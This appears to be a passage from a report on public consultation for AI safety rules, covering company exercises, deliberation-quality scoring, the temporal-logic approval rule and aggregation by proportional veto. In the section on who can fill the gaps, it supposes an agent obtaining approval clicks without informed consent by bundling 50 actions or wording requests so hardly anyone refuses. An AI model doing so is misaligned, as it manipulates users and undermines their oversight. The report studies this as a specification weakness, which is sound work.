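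However, models do not always agree. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol and two other leading models scored 630 turns from 35 debates that GPT-6-sol had written. The table shows how closely the other two agreed with GPT-6-sol, measured by kappa.

| Feature | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.39 | 0.63 |
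| Respect | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Response to a specific earlier point | 0.45 | 0.56 |

On justification, the models' scores agreed little more than would be expected by chance, while the two human coders of the Commons debate had a kappa of 0.61. The comparison is not entirely fair, because debates written by a single model may vary less than politicians' speeches. When nearly every speech deserves the same score, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if the scores usually match. GPT-6-sol was also scoring debates it had written and may have favoured them. Even so, organisers should not rely on one model's justification scores, because another model could rank the same discussions differently.

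*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) proposes testing scoring instructions by checking whether several models agree when they apply them. This helps find unclear instructions, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as taking a long, confident comment for a well-reasoned one. The paper therefore also compares the final scores with outside indicators of discussion quality, which is a better test if the indicators are good.

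Agreement with human coders has a similar weakness. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform. They measured overlap as the number of labels two coders shared divided by the number that either had used. It was 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between humans and models, which researchers would normally take to mean that the models were worse. But an independent expert who compared 855 pairs of labels without knowing their source preferred the human ones 51.5 per cent of the time, and chance could easily explain the difference from an even split. On some labels, the human coders had agreed on an interpretation that the expert rejected.

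This came from one expert's judgement of a different kind of text, so it does not prove that models are good at scoring deliberation, but the same method would work well to test this. Several experts could compare human and automated scores for the same comments without knowing which was which, and check whether the errors mainly affected particular groups, such as people writing in a second language.

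### Do higher scores mean better recommendations?

Even a perfectly reliable measure could measure the wrong thing. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applied AQuA, an automated measure that combines 20 features of a text, to 1,320 discussions among language models. These scored 2.94 on average, compared with 2.98 for human discussions at Europolis, a gap of about a tenth of the standard deviation among the human scores. The models' messages gave reasons, were respectful and were hardly ever sarcastic.

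The result could mean that language models deliberate about as well as people do, or that AQuA gives high scores to polite, orderly text whether or not anyone is weighing the arguments. If many participants in a large online consultation pasted in chatbot answers, the measured quality of the discussion could rise while the public did less thinking.

Neither of the main indexes comes with proof that a higher score leads to better decisions. Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left that question to later research and noted that theorists disagree about the answer. In their 2023 paper, Niemeyer and colleagues suggest testing whether groups that score well on the Discourse Quality Index also score well on their own index, but they did not do so. A high score on their index shows that people's preferences fit their considerations, which makes a recommendation easier to explain and perhaps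 more stable. They did not test whether members of high-scoring forums kept their opinions for longer.

A large deliberative poll would be a good place to test whether scores for discussion quality predict better results, because it has many small groups with the same briefing materials. Researchers could score each group's discussion, then check whether members of the higher-scoring groups answered more factual questions correctly and changed their minds less over the following year. They could also show each group's reasons to people who had not taken part and see which groups persuaded more of them. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average, but one might still argue better because it happened to include well-informed people, so researchers would have to account for what members knew beforehand.

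Even a measure that passed these tests would not show that a safety requirement was correct or complete. Suppose a robot moving at walking pace needs two metres to stop on ice, but every panel member believes it can stop within half a metre. If the members argued carefully, they would receive the same justification scores as if they had known the right distance. If their preferences also fitted their mistaken belief, they would do well on the Deliberative Reason Index too. Engineers could discover the mistake by testing the robot on ice if somebody thought of that condition.

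## What have AI companies and governments asked the public so far?

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. Most of these exercises recruited between 300 and 1,600 people, usually through a survey company, and took each person between a few minutes and a weekend. Few were panels or open votes. In late 2025, Anthropic also questioned tens of thousands of people at a time.

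### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers against the principles and learns to prefer the ones that fit better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write such a list for an experimental model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

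A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large minority of the population.

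Participants used Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't match its totals.) After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, 275 remained, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of them. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", which some people would consider a safety requirement, because a new constitution could not give the model the ability to report anything.

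The researchers chose among the 275 statements using the Polis score that rewards agreement in every opinion group. The votes produced two groups, and the cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it. They chose this cut-off because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. This made the two easier to compare, but the length of the company's list then determined how many of the public's ideas were included. About half of the concepts appeared in both lists. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

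The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's constitution scored 72.3 per cent on a language test and 85.6 per cent on a maths test, against 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the other model. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and human raters found the two about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. But the paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

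Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on public principles without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the public controlled how the model behaved.

Anthropic trained only a research model on the full public constitution. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses to train a model it released.

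### OpenAI and the Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded early work in this area through a grant programme called "Democratic inputs to AI". It also ran its own studies, and in February 2025 it mentioned pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

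OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

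The 80 per cent agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches public opinion. The language model had already learned from data on human preferences, and it may have relied on those preferences wherever the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI mentions this problem. Researchers could measure it by having the model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec and checking how far agreement falls.

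A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. But a researcher cannot read everything if many more people take part. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

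OpenAI also says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so the public has least influence over the rules that take precedence when instructions conflict. OpenAI's reason is that participants judged single answers and did not consider wider effects, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI chose this method, and a panel could have heard evidence about large-scale manipulation before giving its view.

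### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has mostly used deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums. It runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), more than 6,000 people in 32 countries took part in its first full forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. Forums on AI followed in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

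The 2023 forum asked participants what principles should guide chatbots. Over a weekend, they considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. They met by video in small groups, where software rather than a human moderator managed the speaking order, prompted quiet members and intervened if people were rude.

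*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports recruitment in unusual detail. The polling company YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, or about one in eleven of the people surveyed. Most of the other interested people formed a control group.

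Chang and colleagues go too far in calling the participants highly representative and saying that the results apply to each country's general population. YouGov's respondents had all signed up to answer surveys, and two-thirds of those surveyed had no interest in the forum. Weighting corrected for features such as age and education, but not for interest in the subject. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also expressed interest.

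In the forum, people who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious than people who had, though the two groups moved closer together during the discussions. The filter in Collective Constitutional AI, which excluded people unfamiliar with AI, may therefore have made the public constitution less cautious than the public as a whole.

In October 2024, the third forum asked how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should interact with people and personalise what they do. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) presents this forum as a sequel to the one on chatbots. Participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

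The November 2025 forum was about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports these results for the 319 American participants.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
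| The glasses ask the wearer before recording | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| No rules limit how people use the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points, while support fell by only about two, so most of the net increase came from people who had been neutral or had no opinion. Deliberation seems to have helped people form a view more often than it made them switch sides.

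The proposals about recording were written from the wearer's point of view. One began "I think I should control when AI is processing my environment". Participants themselves raised the privacy of bystanders, but a developer can't tell from 85.5 per cent support for control by the wearer what bystanders would accept.

The answers on who should make the rules for public places are also hard to act on, because many participants evidently wanted limits but no institution had majority support to set them. After deliberation, 68 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves according to social norms, 39 per cent wanted governments to decide, and 24 per cent wanted companies to. Yet nearly two-thirds opposed having no rules.

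People also tended to leave these forums with a better opinion of AI. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. This matters because Meta sells AI products and chooses the subjects of its forums. Outside advisers checked the briefing materials, and learning about a technology may simply reassure people. But the Stanford comparison of the ten samples gives no figures for the control groups, so the size of the forums' own effect is uncertain. The rise within each forum also hides a fall between them. Among Americans, the share after deliberation was 54.4 per cent in 2023 and 47.2 per cent in 2025, a drop of 7.2 points. (The report itself says 9.7.)

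### A forum shared by six companies

When a forum is run for one company, its competitors can ignore the answers. In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal supported an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on the same online platform that Meta's forums used.

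Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk, repetitive tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these tasks if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from a user's location or language.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says that consultation helps companies understand what people expect, but it announces no product changes. A shared forum could make changes easier, since a company that adds an approval step on its own may lose customers to a faster rival, but the companies would have to agree in advance how to act on the results. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

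### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which participants answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The organisation says the survey is not a nationally representative poll, and 16 people per country would be too few for one. The survey is more useful for finding ideas and concerns that come up in many places. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced another round on AI agents, alongside the organisation's partnership with the Industry-Wide Forum.

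The Collective Intelligence Project also tries to turn public judgements into tests for AI models, through a project called Weval. Its *Democracy and AI* says that these tests influenced how developers adjusted their models and planned releases in 2025. This claim comes from the organisation itself, but if it is accurate, the tests are a more direct route to safety decisions than a survey report.

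### Anthropic's interviews and national survey

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, which it had tested on 1,250 professionals. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the interviewer asked everyone the same questions about their hopes and fears, then adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories.

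The most common hope, at 19 per cent, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. The most common worry was unreliability (27 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy (22 per cent). These percentages describe Claude users who chose to take part, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. But some of the stories include details useful to a developer, such as one person's account of having to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong.

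Anthropic also commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64 per cent worried about job losses, nearly three times the share in the interviews. Much of this difference may be because the survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms, and more people will tick a worry on a list than mention it unprompted.

The survey also shows why asking only users is risky. Job losses worried 54 per cent of people who use AI at work every day, compared with 70 per cent of people who don't use AI at all. But YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, so the true error could be several times larger than the stated margin of ±0.6 percentage points.

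Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude and that it plans further research on some of the concerns. It intends to repeat the national survey regularly. Anthropic did not ask participants in either study to draft or approve a rule for Claude.

### How the exercises compare

Public bodies and civil-society groups have also set up panels on AI, including Taiwan's assembly on information integrity, the UK People's Panel on AI and Belgium's citizens' panel on AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, both in the United States. The table includes two 2019 British juries on accuracy and explanation as an example of what a panel asks of its members.

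The times marked as estimates assume 15 seconds per vote for Collective Constitutional AI, and 5 to 10 minutes per request for OpenAI's exercise.

| Exercise | Participants | Time or work per person | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | 36 | 5 days | Votes between three systems, with reasons |
| Meta forum on wearables, 2025 | 319 | Group discussions and expert sessions | Ratings of proposals |
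| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | Group discussions and expert sessions | Ratings of proposals |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | about 1,000 | 25 minutes to 3 hours (estimate) | Rankings of answers, with reasons |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | 10 minutes (estimate) | List of principles |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | 1,103 | One online survey | Survey answers and votes on ideas |
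| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | One weekend | Ratings of 38 proposals |
| Anthropic's national survey, 2025 | 51,993 | One questionnaire | Percentages |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 | One interview | Categories and quotations |

Most of these exercises fall between a small panel and mass participation. Their participants had little say over what they discussed. In the deliberative polls and the national survey, participants responded to options the organisers had written. Collective Constitutional AI let participants propose rules, but gave them no expert evidence and no chance to discuss the proposals.

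### Did the sponsors bind themselves to the results?

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation hands over. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Role of the public process | Example with delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company sets the speed limit alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel recommends slower robots, and the company decides what to do |
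| L2 | Writes a decision that applies unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand | A panel sets a limit of 5 km/h, which the company may veto only on stated grounds |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, provided that it is feasible | The company must adopt the panel's limit |
| L4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions and is binding | A new panel meets whenever the company wants to release a heavier robot |
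| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Public bodies decide which questions about robots go to a panel |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1, although two members of their team worked at Meta. They say Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached L1 too. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles. By the same definitions, OpenAI's exercise was at L1, since its staff decided which changes to accept. The Industry-Wide Forum and Anthropic's two large studies were no higher, so none of these company exercises bound its sponsor.

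Meta has given up more power to its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues rate this at L4. But the board is not designed to represent the public, and its broader policy advice is not binding. A company can evidently commit itself to outside decisions, at least on narrow questions.

There are good reasons not to bind a company to the results of every consultation. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding decision can do harm if participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if somebody manipulated the process. Anthropic would have been unwise to promise that all its models would follow rules that people chose in a few minutes without hearing any evidence. This argument is weaker for exercises where people spend a weekend studying the question and a control group shows what changed.

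The case for binding commitments is strongest where a decision has large effects on people who cannot avoid them. A chatbot's tone mainly affects its user, who can often change it or switch to another product, but a pedestrian cannot avoid meeting a delivery robot. Companies also have a practical reason to make binding commitments, because a promise to listen is unlikely to persuade people who do not already trust them. In Anthropic's national survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Rose, who worked at Meta when it developed its forums with Stanford, writes that organisations saw many early exercises as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their main decisions.

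L2 looks like a reasonable next step for safety requirements. The company could still block a dangerous or impossible rule, but outsiders could check whether its reasons were among those it had announced. But an L2 process has to produce a rule the company can apply as written. "Agents should be careful with money" would not qualify, because the company would still have to decide which payments need the user's approval.

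## Are the answers specific enough to become formal safety requirements?

So far, few of the exercises have produced a rule that a company could apply as written, and none has produced one that a verifier could check. Most public answers name something people care about or give an instruction whose key words nobody has defined.

### Five levels of precision

The table shows five levels of precision, using the question of when an AI agent needs a person's permission.

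| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something that matters, with no instruction | Human control |
| Principle | An instruction with undefined key words | An AI agent must not take a high-stakes action without human approval |
| Judged case | A verdict on one situation | The agent should have asked before sending £4,000 to a stranger |
| Measurable limit | An instruction that anyone can check against a record of what the system did | The agent must get its user's confirmation before any payment above £100 |
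| Formal property | A measurable limit in mathematical form, with a permitted chance of failure | The formula in the next part of this section |

The most important boundary is between a principle and a measurable limit. A statement is a principle if two people with the same complete log of what the system did can disagree about whether it obeyed, without either of them misreading the log. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion, asking whether one can prove from an agent's actions that it kept to a rule. The paper adds that this is a matter of degree and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

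Judged cases are hard to place in the order. A verdict on one payment is as exact as a measurable limit for that payment, but it doesn't cover any other payment.

Here is how some results of the exercises described earlier score on this test.

| Output | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution: objectivity, and access for people with disabilities | Principle | The model must prefer the more objective answer, but nothing defines "objective" |
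| Polis statement: "The AI should report illegal activity" | Principle | It doesn't say whose law applies or who receives the report |
| Proposed change to OpenAI's Model Spec: pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent | Principle | People can disagree about what counts as a sign |
| British juries: 31 of 36 members chose the 95 per cent accurate system for diagnosing strokes | Judged case | Jurors compared three imaginary systems and set no minimum accuracy |
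| Meta's forum on wearables: the glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | Measurable limit | A log of commands and recordings would settle it |

The last two outputs are the most precise, and the organisers wrote the options for both. When participants supplied the ideas, the result was a principle.

Specialists often do no better, so it would be unfair to blame this on the public's lack of expertise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of AI agents that use software tools. Of these, 49 had no stated safety requirement, and 19 had only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no explanation of "unsafe". Only seven had verifiable requirements, and two of those had rules only for single tasks. The other five tested agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline tickets. One of their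 rules forbids the agent to help if the customer has already flown part of the journey, which can be checked against the booking record.

Organisers who want precise answers should ask about a particular system with a known set of actions. People can answer "Which of these 12 things may the ticket agent do without asking you?" with a list, but they are likely to answer "What should AI agents never do?" with general principles.

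### The approval rule in temporal logic

"An AI agent must not take a high-stakes action without human approval" is the kind of sentence that almost everyone accepts, as the simulated discussions at Google DeepMind showed. To check it, a verifier needs a version in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order of events. The simplest version is:

□(E → ◆A)

E means that the agent executes a high-stakes action, and A means that a person gives approval. The square means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some earlier step". The whole formula means that whenever the agent executes a high-stakes action, a person gave approval at an earlier step.

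This looks like a faithful translation, but consider the following log.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks to pay a £200 electricity bill |
| 2 | The user approves |
| 3 | The agent pays the bill |
| 4 | The agent sends £9,000 to a stranger |

The log satisfies the formula. At step 4 an approval did come earlier, although it was for the electricity bill. Engineers can fix this by tying each approval to a particular action, a:

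for every action a: □(E(a) → ◆A(a))

Step 4 now breaks the rule. But if the agent pays the same bill again the following month, the old approval still counts unless the engineers treat each payment as a separate action. Even then, the agent could carry out a payment a year after the user approved it, when the user may no longer have the money. A fuller version adds a time limit T and a permitted probability of failure p, and marks the high-stakes actions with H:

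P(for every action a: □(H(a) and E(a) → ◆≤T A(a))) ≥ 1 − p

The symbol ◆≤T means "at some earlier step, no more than T ago". The probability covers a stated period, such as a year of use.

This is roughly the form of specification planned in ARIA's programme. Ammann describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The approval rule concerns only the order of events, so it is easier to check than a limit on harm but protects people less. A user can still approve a payment to a fraudster. A limit on the user's losses would cover fraud too, but the world model would then have to predict how fraudsters and users behave.

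Developers can often enforce an approval rule with ordinary software, without modelling the outside world. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails. For example, when an agent tries to cancel a ticket, a program between the agent and the ticket system asks the user to confirm. One benchmark for voice assistants in cars labels every tool that needs confirmation, so the agent never has to judge which actions are high-stakes.

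Such a check can only stop actions that pass through it. A ticket agent has few tools, so a developer can guard them all. But an agent that controls a computer's mouse and keyboard could send money through the bank's website, and the check would have to recognise a bank transfer from a series of clicks.

### Who can fill the gaps

The formula needs several things that the public's sentence doesn't supply.

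| What the sentence leaves open | A panel with more time | A mass survey with a fixed menu | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are high-stakes? | Can agree on criteria and test them on examples | Can mark which listed actions need approval | Match the answers to the agent's tools |
| Who may approve? | Can consider bystanders, children and employers | Can choose between listed people | Say how to confirm someone's identity |
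| How long does approval last? | Can weigh convenience against changed circumstances | Can choose "once", "for a day" or "until withdrawn" | Say whether the system can enforce it |
| What chance of failure is acceptable? | Can judge, after learning what the numbers mean | Poorly suited | Estimate what is achievable and what it costs |
| Can the world model represent this? | No | No | Yes |

A survey works for the first three questions because people can answer them from everyday experience. Its weakness is that people can only respond to the actions it lists. If nobody thought to list "delete family photos", more responses won't add it, so organisers should first collect the actions through an open call.

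An acceptable chance of failure is harder to specify. If a million people each have an agent that takes one high-stakes action a day, a limit of one failure in a million actions still allows about one unapproved action every day. Panel members could work through such an example with an expert and then say whether they would accept that rate. They may also want different limits for different harms. The nuclear and aviation industries use risk curves, which show how often events that kill at least a given number of people may happen. A panel might accept a small accident once in ten years but want one that kills a hundred people to be far rarer than once in a thousand years. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked researchers how to obtain such curves from society and adapt them to AI.

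Only experts can say what the world model can represent. It can easily include a click on "approve", but not whether the user understood the request, so engineers would probably use the click as a substitute for informed approval. The agent might then get clicks without informed approval by bundling 50 actions into one message, or by wording the message so that hardly anyone refuses. Whether the click is a good enough substitute is a value judgement, so that question should go back to the panel.

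Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about AI model design in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They think most technical details are too specialised for the public to decide directly, but that people can still have preferences about the properties those details affect, such as explainability. They also warn that technical arguments can become a way to override the public. To prevent this, they suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much say each group gets at each stage.

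Panel members would not need to read temporal logic. Ammann wants tools that help people audit a specification by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The four-step log above is one such counterexample. A facilitator could show it to the panel, ask whether the agent behaved acceptably, and have the engineers change the formula until members no longer found cases where a rule that seemed acceptable led to an unacceptable result. This would catch only the mistakes that a person or software had turned into an example.

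### Judged cases and the moral graph

Some researchers would rather collect verdicts on cases than ask people for principles. People often find it easier to say whether an agent should have asked for permission before making a particular payment than to define "high-stakes". For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. The AI & Democracy Foundation, a non-profit, has a project called "Case Law for AI". According to its page *Adoption*, it explores whether methods inspired by courts could better connect public deliberation to AI systems and improve participants' experience.

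It is hard to get from individual cases to a rule. Suppose a panel decides that an agent may pay £40 to the user's electricity company without asking, but must ask before sending £4,000 to a stranger. Both "ask before large payments" and "ask before paying someone new" fit these verdicts, but only the first requires the agent to ask before paying £4,000 to the electricity company. More cases help, but the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of features considered. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Courts deal with this by publishing reasons as well as verdicts, and a panel could do the same.

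Cases can also contradict each other. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind existing benchmarks from their test cases. In one benchmark, an agent for sales staff is supposed to refuse to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", because answering would violate privacy. In another task, it is supposed to answer an almost identical question. No single rule fits both cases, and such conflicts were so common that the researchers switched to a different method. A panel might do better than those benchmarks if members compared similar cases, but organisers would still have to check for contradictions.

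The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, uses a structure called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond in a difficult situation and helps them describe the values behind their answers. Other participants then compare pairs of values and say whether a person who moved from the first value to the second in that situation would have become wiser. If enough participants agree, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second.

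For example, an elderly user might ask an agent to move her savings. One value is to do what she wants promptly, and another is to help her notice what she can't undo. If participants consider the second wiser, the arrow points to it, and the AI system should give it priority in such situations.

A moral graph gives more detail than a list of principles because it shows which value takes priority and when. But "help her notice what she can't undo" would fail the test with the log, since two people could read the whole conversation and disagree about whether the agent had done it. The graph is better suited to training a language model, or to choosing which values engineers should turn into measurable limits.

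### What an aggregation rule needs

Precise wording is also necessary for combining people's judgements, because voting rules require a defined set of options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which options a society consents to. In its model, each person rates every option and reports which ones she accepts, which must be those she rates at or above some personal threshold. The result can contain any number of options, including all or none, and somebody else later chooses among them.

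There are three grounds for excluding an option:

- Too few people accept it. The required share depends on the decision.
- It imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority.
- A clearly better option exists. In particular, if everyone accepts some options, society should not consent to one that somebody rejects.

For the second ground, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members reject it and:

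share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − (group's share of the voters)

Suppose ten people choose when an agent must ask before spending money. Seven want as few interruptions as possible. The other three live on tight budgets and want as much control as possible.

| The agent must ask | Rank for the seven | Rank for the three | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 5 | The seven |
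| Above £500 | 2 | 4 | The seven |
| Above £100 | 3 | 3 | All ten |
| Above £20 | 4 | 2 | The three |
| Always | 5 | 1 | The three |

If an option only needed acceptance by half the voters, "never", "above £500" and "above £100" would all pass. But the three voters with tight budgets make up 0.3 of the ten, so they can block an option if they all prefer more than 0.7 of the options to it. They prefer four of the five options (0.8) to "never", so they can block it. They prefer only three (0.6) to "above £500", so they cannot block it. If only two of the ten voters had tight budgets, they would need to prefer more than 0.8 of the options to the one they wanted to block, so they could not block even "never".

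The third ground then removes "above £500", because everyone accepts "above £100". This leaves one rule that all ten people consent to, and it is specific enough for an engineer to use.

Dong and colleagues prefer a somewhat stronger veto, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the number of all voters. Here it gives the three a strength of 3/7, or about 0.43. This exceeds the 0.4 they need, so they can block "above £500" without help from the third ground. The stronger veto also guarantees that every option that passes is accepted by at least half the voters.

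The researchers tested the rules on the 319 questions in the CoVal data. On 50 of them, a simple majority threshold approved at least one AI answer that a minority could have vetoed under the proportional rule. On 52 questions, the proportional veto alone let through an answer that fewer than half of the participants accepted, while the stronger veto prevented both problems.

These results are a good reason to collect both kinds of input, which most of the exercises described earlier did not do. Polis records whether people agree with a statement but not how they rank the statements they reject. Deliberative polls collect ratings but not the point at which an option becomes unacceptable. For the Moral Machine, Dong and colleagues had to generate the acceptances from models of the voters. An organiser could fix this by also asking people, "Which of these could you live with?"

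The model has two weaknesses for safety requirements. It assumes that people answer truthfully, but someone could claim to reject a tolerable option to help block it. Dong and colleagues leave this problem to later research. The result also depends on which options the organisers include. If they added "above £10,000" in the example, the three would prefer four of the six options (0.67) to it, which is too few for the proportional veto. The three could still block "never", but the second ground would not exclude "above £10,000", which is almost as lax. The third ground would exclude it, but only because everyone happens to accept "above £100".

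### ARIA's programme on public specifications

ARIA has funded some of this research through a strand of its Safeguarded AI programme called TA1.4, or "sociotechnical integration". Its October 2024 call offered £3.4 million to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025. Besides public deliberation, the call covered the governance of organisations that develop AI and ways to combine preferences that people cannot reconcile.

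ARIA chose six teams:

| Lead organisation | Subject |
|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberative processes for AI specifications |
| University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society |
| Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law |
| Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organisations doing advanced AI research |
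| University of Birmingham, with the CISPA research centre in Germany | Checking the safety of AI without revealing private information |

Dong and colleagues' paper came from the Warwick team's project. Its mathematics is useful, but its data came from simulations and from earlier surveys and elections, so nobody used it to write a safety specification. The AI & Democracy Foundation says it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal specifications, but its project page lists no finished specification.

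The wider programme changed direction while these teams were working. ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on machine-learning systems that would use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work and moved the money to the tools. It later shifted its applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second call for uses such as energy and transport.

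ARIA kept the work on public input and said that the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams in this part of the programme would not change. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 also keeps this work and says it will have succeeded if specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But the results now have fewer potential uses. The 2024 call had suggested that mathematical theories from these teams could be used as problems to train machine-learning systems, which ARIA later cancelled. The public also has less to decide about cybersecurity than about an energy grid, because few people would dispute that a firewall should keep intruders out.

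In its 2024 call, ARIA also announced a £1 million second phase to study how such systems affect society, and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. In autumn 2026, ARIA's programme page listed only a cybersecurity call as open.

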